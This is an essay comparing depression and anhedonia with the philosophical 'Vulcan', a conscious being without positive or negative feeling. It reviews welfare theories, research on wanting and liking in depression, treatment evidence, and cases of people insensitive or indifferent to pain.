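# Reduced and absent capacity for feeling: depression, anhedonia and the philosophical Vulcan

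## What separates reduced feeling from no feeling

Depression often reduces a person's capacity to feel pleasure, and sometimes the capacity to feel pain too. Clinicians call a marked reduction of interest or pleasure anhedonia, which also occurs in other disorders. A philosophical Vulcan, an imaginary being that philosophers use to test ideas about harm and moral concern, lacks both capacities. It is conscious and it perceives, thinks and acts, but nothing ever feels good or bad to it. The name comes from the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*, although those aliens don't fit the definition.

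A woman who has loved music all her life puts on a favourite recording several months into a depression and gets no pleasure from it. She hears every note, can tell that the playing is good, and remembers how the piece used to make her feel. She may find the blankness itself distressing. A Vulcan listening to the same recording also hears every note, and may know more about the harmony than she does. But it has never enjoyed or disliked anything, and it cannot be troubled by the lack of enjoyment or by anything else.

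Neither listener enjoys the recording while it plays. It is natural to think the woman is missing something, but it is much harder to say whether the Vulcan is missing anything in a sense that should worry anyone.

### Feeling, and the capacity for it

Philosophers call a being conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, an essay defending the view that Vulcans matter morally, David Chalmers divides consciousness into several kinds. Sensory consciousness is the experience of seeing, hearing and so on. Cognitive and agentive consciousness are, roughly, the experience of thinking and of acting. Affective consciousness, or feeling, is the kind that a Vulcan lacks. It covers pleasure, pain, happiness, sorrow and any other experience that is positive or negative for the one who has it.

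The positive or negative character of an experience is its valence. Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, a book about how to treat beings that may or may not feel, distinguishes valence from arousal, which runs from drowsy to wide awake. He imagines two drugs for a patient in severe pain. One turns the pain into an equally intense pleasure. The other makes the patient drowsy while the pain feels as bad as ever. Barring terrible side effects, doctors would have a strong duty to prescribe the first, and the second would be a minor aid at best. So valence matters most here, and it is what a Vulcan lacks. The definition allows a Vulcan to feel sleepy or alert, provided that neither state is pleasant or unpleasant. Birch describes pain as having a sensory side, which ties it to a place in the body, and an affective side, which is its awfulness. A Vulcan has to lack only the affective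 side, so it could probably still notice a burn and know which finger it was on.

Depression involves feeling something unpleasant, so it is not at the zero point of this scale. In a study that Birch describes, the psychologist James Russell asked people to group twenty-eight common emotion words by similarity, and "depressed" came out on the unpleasant side, between "sad" and "bored". The everyday word does not mean the same thing as the diagnosis, but the point applies to both. A Vulcan cannot feel depressed, just as it cannot feel cheerful.

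Having a feeling also differs from being able to have one. Someone in a dreamless sleep has no experiences but, as Andrew Lee (2025) observes in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, still has the capacity for consciousness. By the same reasoning, a month without pleasure does not show that a person has lost the capacity for pleasure.

Capacities can also be near or remote, which makes the line between reduced feeling and no feeling less clear than the definition suggests. Willem van der Deijl's *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025) illustrates the difference with languages. An English speaker who is silent can speak English at once, but can speak Mandarin only in the sense that she could learn it through years of study. The depressed listener could be in either position. Perhaps a different record would move her tonight, or perhaps only treatment would. The Vulcan cannot feel anything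 as it is now. One can imagine an operation that would give it feelings, but it seems more natural to say that the operation would create a capacity than restore one.

Writers in this debate use the word "sentience" in two ways. Some, such as van der Deijl, mean consciousness of any kind. Others, such as Birch, mean only the capacity for experiences with valence, which is the usual sense in animal law and animal welfare research. A Vulcan is sentient in the first sense but not the second, so whether the slogan that all and only sentient beings matter morally applies to it depends on which sense is meant. Chalmers splits the slogan into two views about moral status, which a being has if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. Under consciousness sentientism, all and only beings that can be conscious in some way have moral status, while under affective sentientism, all and only beings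 that can feel have it.

### The Vulcan, Mr Spock and the zombie

Chalmers brought the philosophical Vulcan, a being with no positive or negative feelings, into the debate in his 2022 book *Reality+*. Galen Strawson had already written in 1994 about "Aldebaranians", who have beliefs, sensations and thoughts but no affect. In 1999 Peter Carruthers invented Phenumb, who can feel pain but whose desires come with no feeling.

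The Vulcans Chalmers imagines still have goals and projects. One might set out to advance science or help the people around it, and it might even act out of self-interest. It pursues these things because it judges them important, and it feels no pleasure when it succeeds. It would never eat a good meal for enjoyment or show anger or joy. One of the main disputes between Chalmers and his critics is whether such a being really desires anything.

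Mr Spock has feelings but controls them. The Vulcans of *Star Trek* can presumably feel bodily pain and pleasure. They also have ordinary emotions, which they have learned to control, but every few years they lose control and wild emotion breaks out. Spock is also half human and has some human emotions. Chalmers concludes that none of these characters is a philosophical Vulcan.

Readers may confuse the Vulcan with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is as much like a human as possible, at least in its behaviour, but has no conscious experience. A zombie might weep at a piece of music without experiencing either the music or its own weeping. A Vulcan would consciously hear the music but would not weep. Someone who judged by tears would attribute to the zombie a feeling it does not have.

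A Vulcan is possible in principle only if some conscious states have no valence. Chalmers thinks that many have none. Many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and the standard scientific models of affect include a neutral point between positive and negative. An opponent could reply that every experience feels at least slightly good or bad. If so, a conscious being without feeling would be impossible.

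### Picturing the right creature

In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Declan Smithies argues that Vulcans have no moral status. He suspects that people who disagree are accidentally imagining Vulcans with some feeling, which is easy to do even when you know the definition. He gives three cautions against this mistake.

A Vulcan lacks both sensory pleasure and pleasure in facts, but people imagining one tend to remove only the first. Smithies illustrates pleasure in facts with Fred Feldman's case of a motorcyclist who has survived a crash. A powerful anaesthetic has shut off all the man's sensations, but he is still pleased to be alive. Philosophers call this attitudinal pleasure, and Smithies regards sensory pleasure as just one variety of it, the variety that concerns sensations or what they represent. When a Vulcan's theory survives a hard test, the Vulcan can register the result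 and judge it important, but it cannot be pleased. Anyone who imagines it feeling even quiet satisfaction is imagining a different being, one for which it is much easier to feel concern.

A Vulcan must also lack felt desire and emotion, since a person who longs for a holiday or dreads an exam already feels something good or bad about it. Smithies treats such states as forms of pleasure and displeasure. On his account, to feel a desire is to take pleasure in the thought of having something, or displeasure in the thought of not having it. In another version of the paper, *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, he leaves open whether affect includes more than pleasure and displeasure, because hunger and unrequited love can feel unpleasant while still presenting their objects as attractive. A Vulcan would lack all of these states either way, but the distinction could matter a good deal for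 a patient, who might stop enjoying things and still feel drawn to them.

Smithies says that depression and anhedonia diminish the capacity for feeling without eliminating it, and he calls it cheating to imagine a person with one of them and label the result a Vulcan. This caution applies to the woman with the record. Even if nothing can be good or bad for a Vulcan, we can't yet conclude anything about a patient from that, however little the patient feels. Smithies assumes that the capacity survives in such patients, but he offers no clinical evidence for this, and the claim needs it.

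### What is good for a being, and whether it matters

Whether either listener is badly off depends on what it means for something to be good or bad *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. A painting is not a welfare subject, that is, a being for whom things can go well or badly. Lee distinguishes the question of what makes a being better or worse off from the question of what a being must have for those words to apply to it. His answer to the second is consciousness. He argues that it makes sense to ask whether a conscious creature has a life worth living, but not whether a houseplant does.

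Philosophers usually sort the answers to the question of what makes a being better off into three groups:

- **Hedonism:** a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, and nothing else counts in itself.
- **Desire theories:** a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are in fact fulfilled, whether or not this feels good.
- **Objective-list theories:** some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person in themselves, and not merely because the person enjoys or wants them.

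If hedonism is true, nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for it. On other theories of well-being, the answer depends on details such as whether the Vulcan's goals amount to desires. Van der Deijl remarks that Chalmers is not quite clear about whether Vulcans lack everything that could make a life go better or worse, so he uses a separate term, "Neutral", for a conscious being whose life contains nothing good or bad for it. A Vulcan may or may not be Neutral in this sense.

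According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is at least some moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for others. Some philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees, and they call the highest degree, which people ordinarily grant to human adults, full moral status. A thing can also matter without having moral status. Smithies points out that it would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting for one's own convenience, but he thinks this would be wrong because of how the loss affects beings who have a welfare.

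Lee reports that nearly everyone thinks a being with a welfare has moral status. Whether a being without one could have it is controversial, and Smithies assumes that it could not. A blog post, *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), gives a reason not to merge welfare and moral status too quickly. Suppose that a Vulcan's life contains no basic goods or bads. That lack might itself be bad for the Vulcan, compared with the life it could have had. There would then be strong moral reason to give it the capacity to feel, if anyone knew how, and it would be strange to owe this to a being without moral status.

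Anyone judging a particular case needs to answer five questions in order, because a mistake on an early one makes the later answers unreliable.

1. Is the being conscious at all? If it is a zombie, its tears and smiles are no evidence of feeling.
2. What exactly is missing? Enjoyment, distress, felt desire and the motivation to act are different things, and a being may lose one and keep another.
3. Is the missing capacity weak, blocked or absent, and could anything bring it back?
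4. Given what remains, can anything be good or bad for this being, and on which theories of welfare?
5. Does the being matter for its own sake, and how much do its interests count against those of others?

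## What depression and anhedonia take away, and what they leave

The woman who gets no pleasure from her favourite recording probably has anhedonia, but so do people with quite different symptoms. *Using the experience sampling methodology to measure anhedonia and its correlates* (Beames, Uyttebroek and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on anhedonia in daily life, uses the traditional psychiatric definition, for which a marked loss of either interest or pleasure is enough. This definition fits a man who never puts on a record any more but enjoys one when a friend plays it, and also a man who plays one every evening out of habit and feels nothing.

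Low mood and anhedonia are the two core symptoms of major depression. A diagnosis requires at least one of them, along with other symptoms such as poor sleep or fatigue, so a person can have major depression without anhedonia. But anhedonia affects nearly 90% of people with major depression, according to *New study finds treating anhedonia yields better outcomes for depression and anxiety*, a news release from Southern Methodist University.

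In an article for PsyPost (2023), a researcher recounts interviews about depression in which many young people described losing drive as well as joy. Some felt this only about particular things, such as going to school or seeing friends. Others had lost the wish to do anything, including to go on living.

### Four steps in responding to a reward

Suppose a friend offers the woman a concert ticket. She may or may not look forward to the concert, make the effort to cross town, enjoy the music, and come away more inclined to go again. Researchers study these steps separately, as anticipation, effort, consummation (getting the reward) and reward learning. If any one of them fails for long enough, she will stop going to concerts, and an observer couldn't easily tell which one had failed.

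In *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment*, Penninx, Kas and colleagues (2026) report on a meeting of 24 researchers, drug developers and people with experience of mental illness. They argue that "anhedonia" is too broad a label and that a single mechanism is unlikely to explain it. They distinguish anticipatory anhedonia, or reduced wanting, from consummatory anhedonia, or reduced liking. Dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, seems to matter most for anticipation, effort and learning. Enjoyment may also depend on the brain's own opioids and cannabis-like chemicals. Some people mainly lose pleasure in other people's company, and others mainly in food, touch or music. Loss of motivation also overlaps with apathy. Many patients have both apathy and anhedonia, but some have only one.

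*An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* cites studies in which people with depression had trouble learning from rewards and valuing options. The trouble with learning is easy to overlook because it doesn't feel like anything in particular. In one kind of test, healthy people gradually come to favour whichever response is rewarded more often. People with melancholic depression, a form that often involves loss of appetite, may not develop this preference. For someone like this, a good evening at a concert might do little to make the next one seem worth the trouble.

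### Wanting and liking

The distinction between wanting and liking comes largely from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. Wanting, in his sense, is a motivational pull towards a reward, and liking is the pleasure of having it. People tend to want what they like, so the two are hard to separate in ordinary life, but experimenters have separated them in rodents.

*Trait Anticipatory Pleasure Predicts Effort Expenditure for Reward*, a study of human motivation, summarises the animal evidence. Mice genetically engineered to have unusually high dopamine pursue food with exaggerated vigour, while rodents without dopamine show little inclination to approach it. But both react normally when they taste something sweet, as far as observers can judge from responses such as licking the lips. Changing dopamine therefore changes how hard the animals pursue food without visibly changing how much they like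 it. These experiments don't show whether wanting itself feels good or bad, which matters here because Smithies counts felt desire as a kind of pleasure or displeasure.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge applies the distinction between wanting and liking to anhedonia. Many patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease give normal ratings to ice cream and other sensory treats while having them, even though they attach little value to pleasant things in their lives generally. Some investigators have concluded that these patients have lost wanting but kept liking. Berridge is more cautious about major depression, saying only that this may be true of some patients. In 2011, the psychologists Michael Treadway and David Zald, who brought the distinction into research on depression, used the term "motivational anhedonia" for a reduced drive to do pleasant things.

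People with only motivational anhedonia can still feel pleasure but lack the motivation to seek it. The woman with the record isn't a good example of this, since she did put the record on and felt nothing. People like her matter most for the comparison with Vulcans, so we need to know how many depressed people are like her.

### What the usual measures can show

Researchers most often measure anhedonia with a questionnaire, the Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale. Respondents think about the last few days and say how far they agree with 14 statements, such as "I would enjoy a warm bath or refreshing shower". Penninx and colleagues place it among the scales that emphasise consummatory pleasure, the pleasure felt during an experience, and many studies use it to measure a person's capacity to enjoy things. Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) object in *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation,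 of food rewards in depression* that respondents aren't having these experiences when they answer, so they have to imagine or remember them. The scale therefore can't distinguish a person who would enjoy nothing from one who wrongly expects to enjoy nothing.

The Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task relies on what people choose rather than what they say. Participants choose repeatedly between an easy task for a small reward and a harder one for a larger reward, with varying odds of being paid. Their choices show how much effort a reward is worth to them and how they weigh its size and likelihood but, as Penninx and colleagues point out, not whether they enjoy the money. Depression also brings fatigue, and a tired person may well choose the easy task while wanting the larger reward as much as anyone.

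Animal researchers face a similar problem. Rats drink less sugar water after prolonged stress, and scientists have long taken this to mean that the rats like it less. Schulz and colleagues cite a recent computational analysis of these tests which found that how much the animals drink also depends on how much they want it. So the standard animal model of anhedonia can't separate liking from wanting.

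The obvious remedy is to give people something pleasant and ask them about it while they are experiencing it. This still relies on self-report, but people are reporting on the present.

### The taste experiment

Schulz and colleagues did this with snacks, comparing 52 people with major depression to 51 healthy people who had never had a depressive episode. Participants averaged about 29 years old. The patients averaged 27.6 on the Beck Depression Inventory, a common measure of severity, and the controls averaged 3.3. The patients also had much higher anhedonia scores, averaging 18.0 out of a possible 42 on the Snaith-Hamilton scale, compared with 6.6 for the controls. Just over half the patients were taking no antidepressant.

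The participants fasted overnight. They first rated how much they liked and wanted foods shown in pictures, including seven snacks such as cookies, pretzels, raisins and strawberry gummies. Later the researchers gave them the real snacks. They rated each snack again after looking at it and smelling it, then tasted and rated it in three more rounds. The liking scale ran from −100, the strongest disliking imaginable, to +100, the strongest liking imaginable, and the wanting scale from 0 to 100.

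The team expected patients to report less liking or wanting, and people with higher anhedonia scores to enjoy the food less when they tasted it but not to want it less. The results were nearly the opposite. The table gives the estimated difference between patients and controls, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A negative number means patients gave lower ratings.

| Rating | Pictures of the snacks | Real snacks |
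|---|---|---|
| Wanting (0 to 100) | −5.17 (−10.10 to −0.15) | +1.56 (−3.27 to 6.40) |
| Liking (−100 to 100) | +0.21 (−6.54 to 6.96) | +2.87 (−2.10 to 7.84) |

The patients wanted the snacks about five points less when they saw the pictures. This result is barely statistically significant (p = .046). If there were no real difference, about one study in twenty would find a gap at least this large. When the snacks were present, the gap in wanting disappeared. The patients showed no sign of liking the food less at either stage. For the real snacks, the confidence interval leaves room for a shortfall in liking of only about two points, on a scale where 6.2 points separate "neutral" from "like slightly". It is therefore unlikely that these patients enjoyed these foods much less on average.

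Schulz and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to test whether patients' liking fell relative to controls' between the pictures and the real food. The data were about nine times more likely if it did not fall. For people with higher anhedonia scores, the figure was nearly eleven. For wanting, the two figures were about sixteen and twelve. The Bayes factors concern the change from picture to food, not the level of enjoyment, so the narrow confidence interval is more direct evidence that enjoyment was normal.

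The evidence for reduced wanting is weaker. The Bayes factor for the difference between patients and controls when they saw the pictures was only 2.19, which the researchers class as anecdotal. The link between higher anhedonia scores and less wanting was clearer (a correlation of −0.27 and a Bayes factor of 17.75), but this analysis pooled patients and controls, so it may partly reflect the group difference. Patients with melancholic depression accounted for most of the lower wanting. This form of depression often reduces appetite, so some of the result may be specific to food rather than true of rewards in general.

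In the University of Bonn's *Depression dampens anticipation, not enjoyment* (2026), a press statement about the study, Corinna Schulz says that desire increased again as soon as the food was available. The increase was small. Between the pictures and the real snacks, wanting rose by about one point among patients and dropped by 5.7 points among healthy participants. On these figures, the gap closed mainly because the healthy group had wanted the snacks more in pictures than in reality. Schulz and colleagues discuss this optimism, alongside the possibility that patients underestimate rewards.

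Seven snacks are a narrow basis for generalising. The researchers acknowledge that social and other rewards might give different results, and that people who volunteer for a study may differ from those who don't. The average patient was moderately depressed and well enough to spend hours in a laboratory. The liking scale could also hide a difference between patients and healthy people, because participants rated each snack against the strongest liking they could imagine. If months of depression had weakened the strongest liking a patient could imagine, she might give a faint pleasure the same rating a healthy person would give a stronger one. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the ratings alone could not reveal it.

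In an earlier study from the same group, *Altered food liking in depression is driven by macronutrient composition*, Thurn, Schulz and colleagues (2025) report that liking for food does change in depression, depending on the nutrients in it. According to the preprint, Thurn (2024), 54 patients and 63 healthy people rated 60 foods and 20 other items. If patients like some kinds of food more than healthy people do and other kinds less, an average over a handful of snacks could hide both differences.

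### Pleasure over the course of a day

Beames and colleagues reviewed 113 articles that used experience sampling, 47 of them about depression. In this method, people answer short questions about their activities and feelings during daily life, typically when a phone prompts them several times a day for about a week.

On average, people with more depressive symptoms reported less pleasure. A smaller share of their events were pleasant, and they got less pleasure from those events. Studies of people diagnosed with depression gave similar results. Beames and colleagues also cite meta-analyses of questionnaires in which people with depression reported deficits in both anticipation and enjoyment, with no consistent difference between the two. These findings seem to contradict the taste experiment.

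But the review also covers studies of how people's feelings change when something good happens. Positive feeling rose with pleasant events and company, and the size of the rise generally did not depend on how depressed or anhedonic people were at the start. Beames and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a pervasive failure of enjoyment. They think people's reactions to particular events may be intact while their average pleasure over the day is low.

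A little arithmetic shows how both findings could be true. Treat a person's pleasure at any moment as a baseline plus a reaction to whatever is happening:

*pleasure = baseline + (responsiveness × how good the event is)*

Suppose that Ben is healthy and Anna is depressed, and that lunch with a friend raises Ben's pleasure from five points to seven and Anna's from three to five. Anna reports less pleasure during lunch, even though her reaction is just as large. If Ben has lunch with a friend every week and Anna only once a month, the difference in their average pleasure grows. Anna enjoys lunch less than Ben if "enjoys" means how good she feels at the table, but not if it means how much better lunch makes her feel.

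By the same arithmetic, weak wanting could lower average pleasure without damaging liking, because a person who isn't drawn to lunch stops arranging it. One of the studies in the review followed adolescents and young adults and found that looking forward to something predicted feeling better later, which predicted being more active, and that these links also ran in reverse. The link between anticipation and activity was weaker in those with more depressive symptoms. In the taste experiment, patients didn't have to seek out the cookies, because the researchers brought them.

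A depressed person whose days contain few pleasures may be right to expect few tomorrow. In another study in the review, depressed and healthy participants both predicted future pleasure accurately, although both expected more displeasure than they later felt. This makes it harder to explain anhedonia as a mistake about the future that a few good experiences would correct.

The evidence for normal reactions also has a serious weakness. In many of these studies, participants rated how pleasant an event was, and researchers checked whether their mood rose with the rating. Suppose depression halves the pleasure a woman gets from parties, and she rates each party by how much she enjoyed it. Her ratings and her mood will both rise half as much as before, so the relation between them will look normal. The taste experiment is less open to this problem because everyone tasted the same snacks, but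 snacks are a very small part of what people enjoy.

The studies also vary widely in quality. Researchers often wrote their own questions, and only three studies developed and tested questions about anhedonia for this kind of use. Eighty-eight of the 113 articles gave no calculation to justify the number of participants. A small study can easily miss a real difference in how strongly people react, so a finding of no difference is weaker evidence here than it may seem.

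The most plausible reading is that many people with depression can still enjoy things when they experience them, but they want less, do less and have a lower baseline mood. Some may also get less pleasure from the experiences themselves. Group averages can hide these people, and the studies provide little evidence about the most severely ill, including any who might have lost nearly all feeling.

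### Sadness, anxiety and the distress of feeling numb

Depressed people who lose pleasure usually still have negative feelings. Beames and colleagues found that people with more anhedonia tended to have less positive feeling and more negative feeling in daily life. In one of the studies they describe, sadness and loss of pleasure were more closely linked from moment to moment in people with more depressive symptoms.

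Stress seems to worsen the loss of pleasure. People with symptoms of depression, bipolar disorder or psychosis reported less pleasure when they were stressed, and in some studies also the next time they were asked or the next day. Social withdrawal may be one reason. In a study of adolescents and young adults, participants withdrew from other people after stressful days, and withdrawal was associated with more anhedonia. Anxiety also often accompanies depression. One study found that depressed people with an anxiety disorder looked forward to things no less than depressed people without one, so anxiety may add to a patient's distress without further reducing the pleasure of looking forward to things.

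A depressed person has typically lost some of their capacity for positive feeling, while their capacity for negative feeling is intact or even greater.

Some patients, however, describe a dulling of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which clinicians fill in after an interview, includes an item called "inability to feel". Its top rating is for patients who feel emotionally paralysed, cannot feel anger, grief or pleasure, and feel nothing for close family and friends, which may itself be painful.

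It seems contradictory that someone who can't feel grief could grieve over that inability. One explanation is that numbness is selective. A father may feel nothing when his daughter hugs him and then feel dreadful about having felt nothing. His distress is good evidence that he can still have experiences with negative valence, however little else he feels. Another possibility is that he only judges that his numbness is terrible, without feeling bad about it. A clinician who hears him say "I can't bear it" will naturally assume he is distressed, and will nearly always have other signs to go on, such as tears, agitation or a sleepless night. None of these is conclusive, but together they make real distress the much more likely explanation.

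Frequent sadness also does not imply strong reactions to bad news. A patient can have both a low baseline mood and weak reactions, so they may be miserable all day and hardly more miserable when a relative falls ill.

People taking antidepressants sometimes find that feelings of all kinds have become fainter, which patients and clinicians call emotional blunting. The review *Anhedonia and Depressive Disorders* concludes that selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, the most familiar class of antidepressant, have shown limited benefit for anhedonia and may make it worse in some people. It can therefore be difficult to tell whether a patient's numbness is a side effect or a remaining symptom of depression. It helps to know whether the numbness began before or after the patient started the drug, and whether sadness lifted at the same time.

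On average, however, these drugs appear to reduce the inability to feel. Penninx and colleagues describe an analysis of individual patients' data from trials, in which antidepressants that do not act mainly on dopamine reduced ratings of "inability to feel" more than those that do. This surprised researchers who had attributed anhedonia to dopamine. The improvement may also have been partly independent of the improvement in mood. These findings are compatible with the reports of blunting, because a drug can help most people feel more and still leave a minority feeling less.

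### How far treatment brings pleasure back

Standard treatments for depression reduce anhedonia only modestly. A 2025 meta-analysis by Daniel Pugh of University College London and colleagues combined 22 randomised trials with 3,287 adult participants. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Evidence-Based Treatments Modestly Improve Anhedonia in Depression*, the trials tested drugs and psychological therapies that meet the health guidelines used in England. Treated participants had less anhedonia afterwards than those given a placebo, usual care or a place on a waiting list (standardised difference 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.43).

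A standardised difference of 0.26 means the averages of the two groups were about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen treated patient would have less anhedonia than a randomly chosen untreated one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Pugh and colleagues note that earlier meta-analyses found larger effects on depressive symptoms overall. They found no difference between drugs and psychological therapies. In-person therapy reduced anhedonia more than therapy by telephone or video.

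Drugs that raise dopamine, which might be expected to help if the main problem is wanting, appear to reduce anhedonia only modestly. *Pro-dopaminergic pharmacological interventions for anhedonia in depression*, a regularly updated review, covers six trials that compared such drugs with a placebo in 2,076 participants. The drugs reduced anhedonia by 0.24 standard deviations after eight weeks, almost the same as treatments in general. The result of a new trial would be expected to fall anywhere between a sizeable benefit and a slight harm. Three of the six trials used a scale of motivation and energy, so even this modest effect may have had little to do with enjoyment. In animals, the same class of drugs had a much larger effect, 1.34 standard deviations, on the preference for sugar water. That test separates liking from wanting poorly, so the contrast is a reason to be wary of the animal results.

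Psychological treatments show a similar pattern over longer periods. The review *Anhedonia* describes an analysis of cognitive behavioural therapy and behavioural activation, in which patients plan and carry out rewarding activities. Scores on the Snaith-Hamilton scale improved for six months and then levelled off without reaching the normal range. Patients who began with more anhedonia also had worse long-term results, particularly with behavioural activation. This counts slightly against the theory that patients need only to get closer to their rewards, since behavioural activation is designed to help them do that. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the therapy may not do enough to address patients' low expectations.

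Some newer treatments try to increase pleasure directly. Positive affect treatment trains people to plan enjoyable activities, savour them and notice how what they do affects how they feel. Neuroscience News reports a trial with 98 adults in which it did better than a more conventional therapy focused on negative feelings. But according to a summary by the Beck Institute, which trains therapists, the advantage came mainly from larger reductions in symptoms of depression and anxiety. The trial is therefore better evidence that the treatment relieves distress than that it restores pleasure.

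More direct evidence that reactions can recover comes from people who did not primarily have depression. *Anhedonia* also describes a trial with 63 veterans who had chronic pain and had taken opioids for a long time. Those given a mindfulness-based treatment had lower anhedonia scores afterwards than those in a support group. Their brains and skin also responded more to images or other cues of natural rewards, and those whose brain responses to savouring these cues grew most also improved most. Questionnaire scores could have improved because people had become more hopeful, but the brain and skin responses make it more likely, though not certain, that the veterans were also feeling more.

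A small average benefit could mean that every patient improves slightly, or that a few improve greatly while most stay the same. It therefore gives a clinician little help with the woman and her record. If she has tried two treatments and still feels nothing when the music plays, her symptom is stubborn, but she may only need a third treatment or more time.

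## Whether any human being lacks feeling altogether

Most depressed people can still feel wretched, so depression is unlikely to provide an example of a human Vulcan. Some neurological and genetic conditions come closer. Chalmers writes that, as far as he knows, no human being is a philosophical Vulcan, although some syndromes tend in that direction. He discusses these syndromes only briefly, but the original case reports allow a stricter test.

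Most of the candidates clearly have moods or emotions that feel good or bad, so they are not Vulcans. One or two are harder to rule out, because observers saw no sign of feeling but could not show that feeling was absent.

### People born without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can break a bone or burn a hand without feeling pain. Faults in any of several genes can cause the condition. Some faults stop pain-sensing nerve cells from developing, while others block the cells' signals.

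*Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) describes five adults with one of the rarer forms of congenital insensitivity to pain. Three had bitten off the tips of their tongues as children, and all five had lost the ends of fingers or toes after small injuries became infected. They could feel touch, itch and tickle. They also had a full range of emotions, including painful ones, and Zhang and colleagues report that people with the two more common forms feel emotional pain too. The evidence is modest, since it comes largely from interviews and four of the five belonged to one extended family, but a single real experience of sorrow is enough to show that a person isn't a Vulcan.

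*Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, describes a brain imaging study in which people with the condition watched others in pain. Two regions associated with the unpleasantness of pain became active, as they did in the comparison group. This fits what people with the condition say about themselves, though it doesn't prove that the viewers were distressed.

Some people with a pain insensitivity disorder still feel some kinds of pain. *A novel human pain insensitivity disorder caused by a point mutation* describes a family whose affected members can use a broken limb without discomfort but still get headaches and backache, and felt pain in childbirth.

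In some people, pain that seems absent is only suppressed. Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*, studied mice that lacked a sodium channel which pain-sensing nerve cells use for signalling, and found that the animals' nerve cells made extra opioids, the body's own painkillers. So they gave naloxone, which blocks opioids, to a woman born without the same channel. She was normally unaware of a brief, painfully hot stimulus, but on naloxone she detected it 80% of the time and also mentioned pain in a leg she had fractured several times.

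The follow-up study, *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans*, tested two men with the same deficiency by heating their forearms for 25 seconds. Naloxone greatly increased one man's pain but had no apparent effect on the other's. The man who did not respond had learned as a teenager to avoid injury by noticing a tingling sensation, which grew stronger as the temperature rose above 42°C but never felt unpleasant. The three had similar histories, and no one could have used these to predict which of them would feel pain on the drug.

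### Pain that the person does not mind

A person may also feel pain and not care about it. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a case report and literature review, calls this indifference to pain, as opposed to insensitivity. The most striking form of indifference is pain asymbolia, which follows brain damage.

Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel published the first known case of pain asymbolia in Vienna in 1928. *Die Schmerzasymbolie* (Jahn and Steinberg, 2020) retells it from the original papers. Anna H., a 73-year-old saleswoman, had suddenly developed trouble speaking and carrying out movements, apparently because of a stroke. After finding that pinpricks didn't upset her, her doctors hit and pinched her, poured cold water over her limbs, held a flame to her finger, whistled shrilly in her ear and burned magnesium wire in front of her eyes. None of it seemed to cause her discomfort.

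She noticed all of it, though. She rubbed the places the doctors had pricked, sometimes laughed, and offered them new places to try. When they asked whether it hurt, she said yes, and once she thanked them because it had hurt so much. Her face changed much as a face normally does in pain, and a very strong stimulus made her arm or leg twitch. But the doctors did not see the usual changes in her pupils or heart rate, and she never tried to get away. She also hurt herself with a needle and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity.

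On the obvious reading, Anna H. still sensed pain but no longer found it awful. But after seeing a similar patient, Schilder thought that the experience of pain might have become ambivalent or even pleasurable. If so, pain felt at least partly good to Anna H. Her aphasia makes it hard to decide between these readings, because she may not have been able to say what she meant. Either way, she was friendly, amused and curious, which would be unexpected in a being without feeling.

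She died three months later, and the autopsy showed damage in the left parietal lobe, including the region Schilder had predicted. By 1930 he had collected eleven cases, and some of the patients regained normal reactions to pain.

The condition has remained rare, with about 30 reported cases according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. In *Pain suffering and the self*, Gerrans (2024) quotes a 1988 report on six patients who neither pulled away from painful stimuli nor reacted to them with normal emotion. Five of them ignored verbal threats. They also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

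Gerrans describes a dispute about what patients with asymbolia have lost. On one account, they have lost the emotional response to pain. On another, their condition resembles depersonalization, in which people feel detached from themselves and may say that a pain seems to be somebody else's. The unpleasantness might then still be there in some form, although it is hard to imagine what it would be like if it seemed to belong to nobody. Gerrans tries to reconcile the two accounts. Both concern pain and danger, and neither implies that the patients have stopped enjoying meals or missing their families.

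### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, comes much closer to lacking negative feeling in general. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66 she had a hand operation that is normally very painful, and she rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day. After a hip replacement the year before, all her ratings had been 0 except for a single 1. She had often cut or burned herself without pain, and sometimes noticed a burn only after smelling her burning flesh. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a brief "pleasant glow" in the mouth.

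The genetic explanation is that Cameron has a common variant that weakens an enzyme called FAAH, and that she also lacks a small piece of DNA near the gene for it. FAAH breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects, and about three times as much of two related substances.

At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She told the researchers she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. They describe her as happy, talkative and optimistic. Chalmers says she appears close to meeting the half of the conditions for a Vulcan that concerns negative experience, but has no shortage of positive experience.

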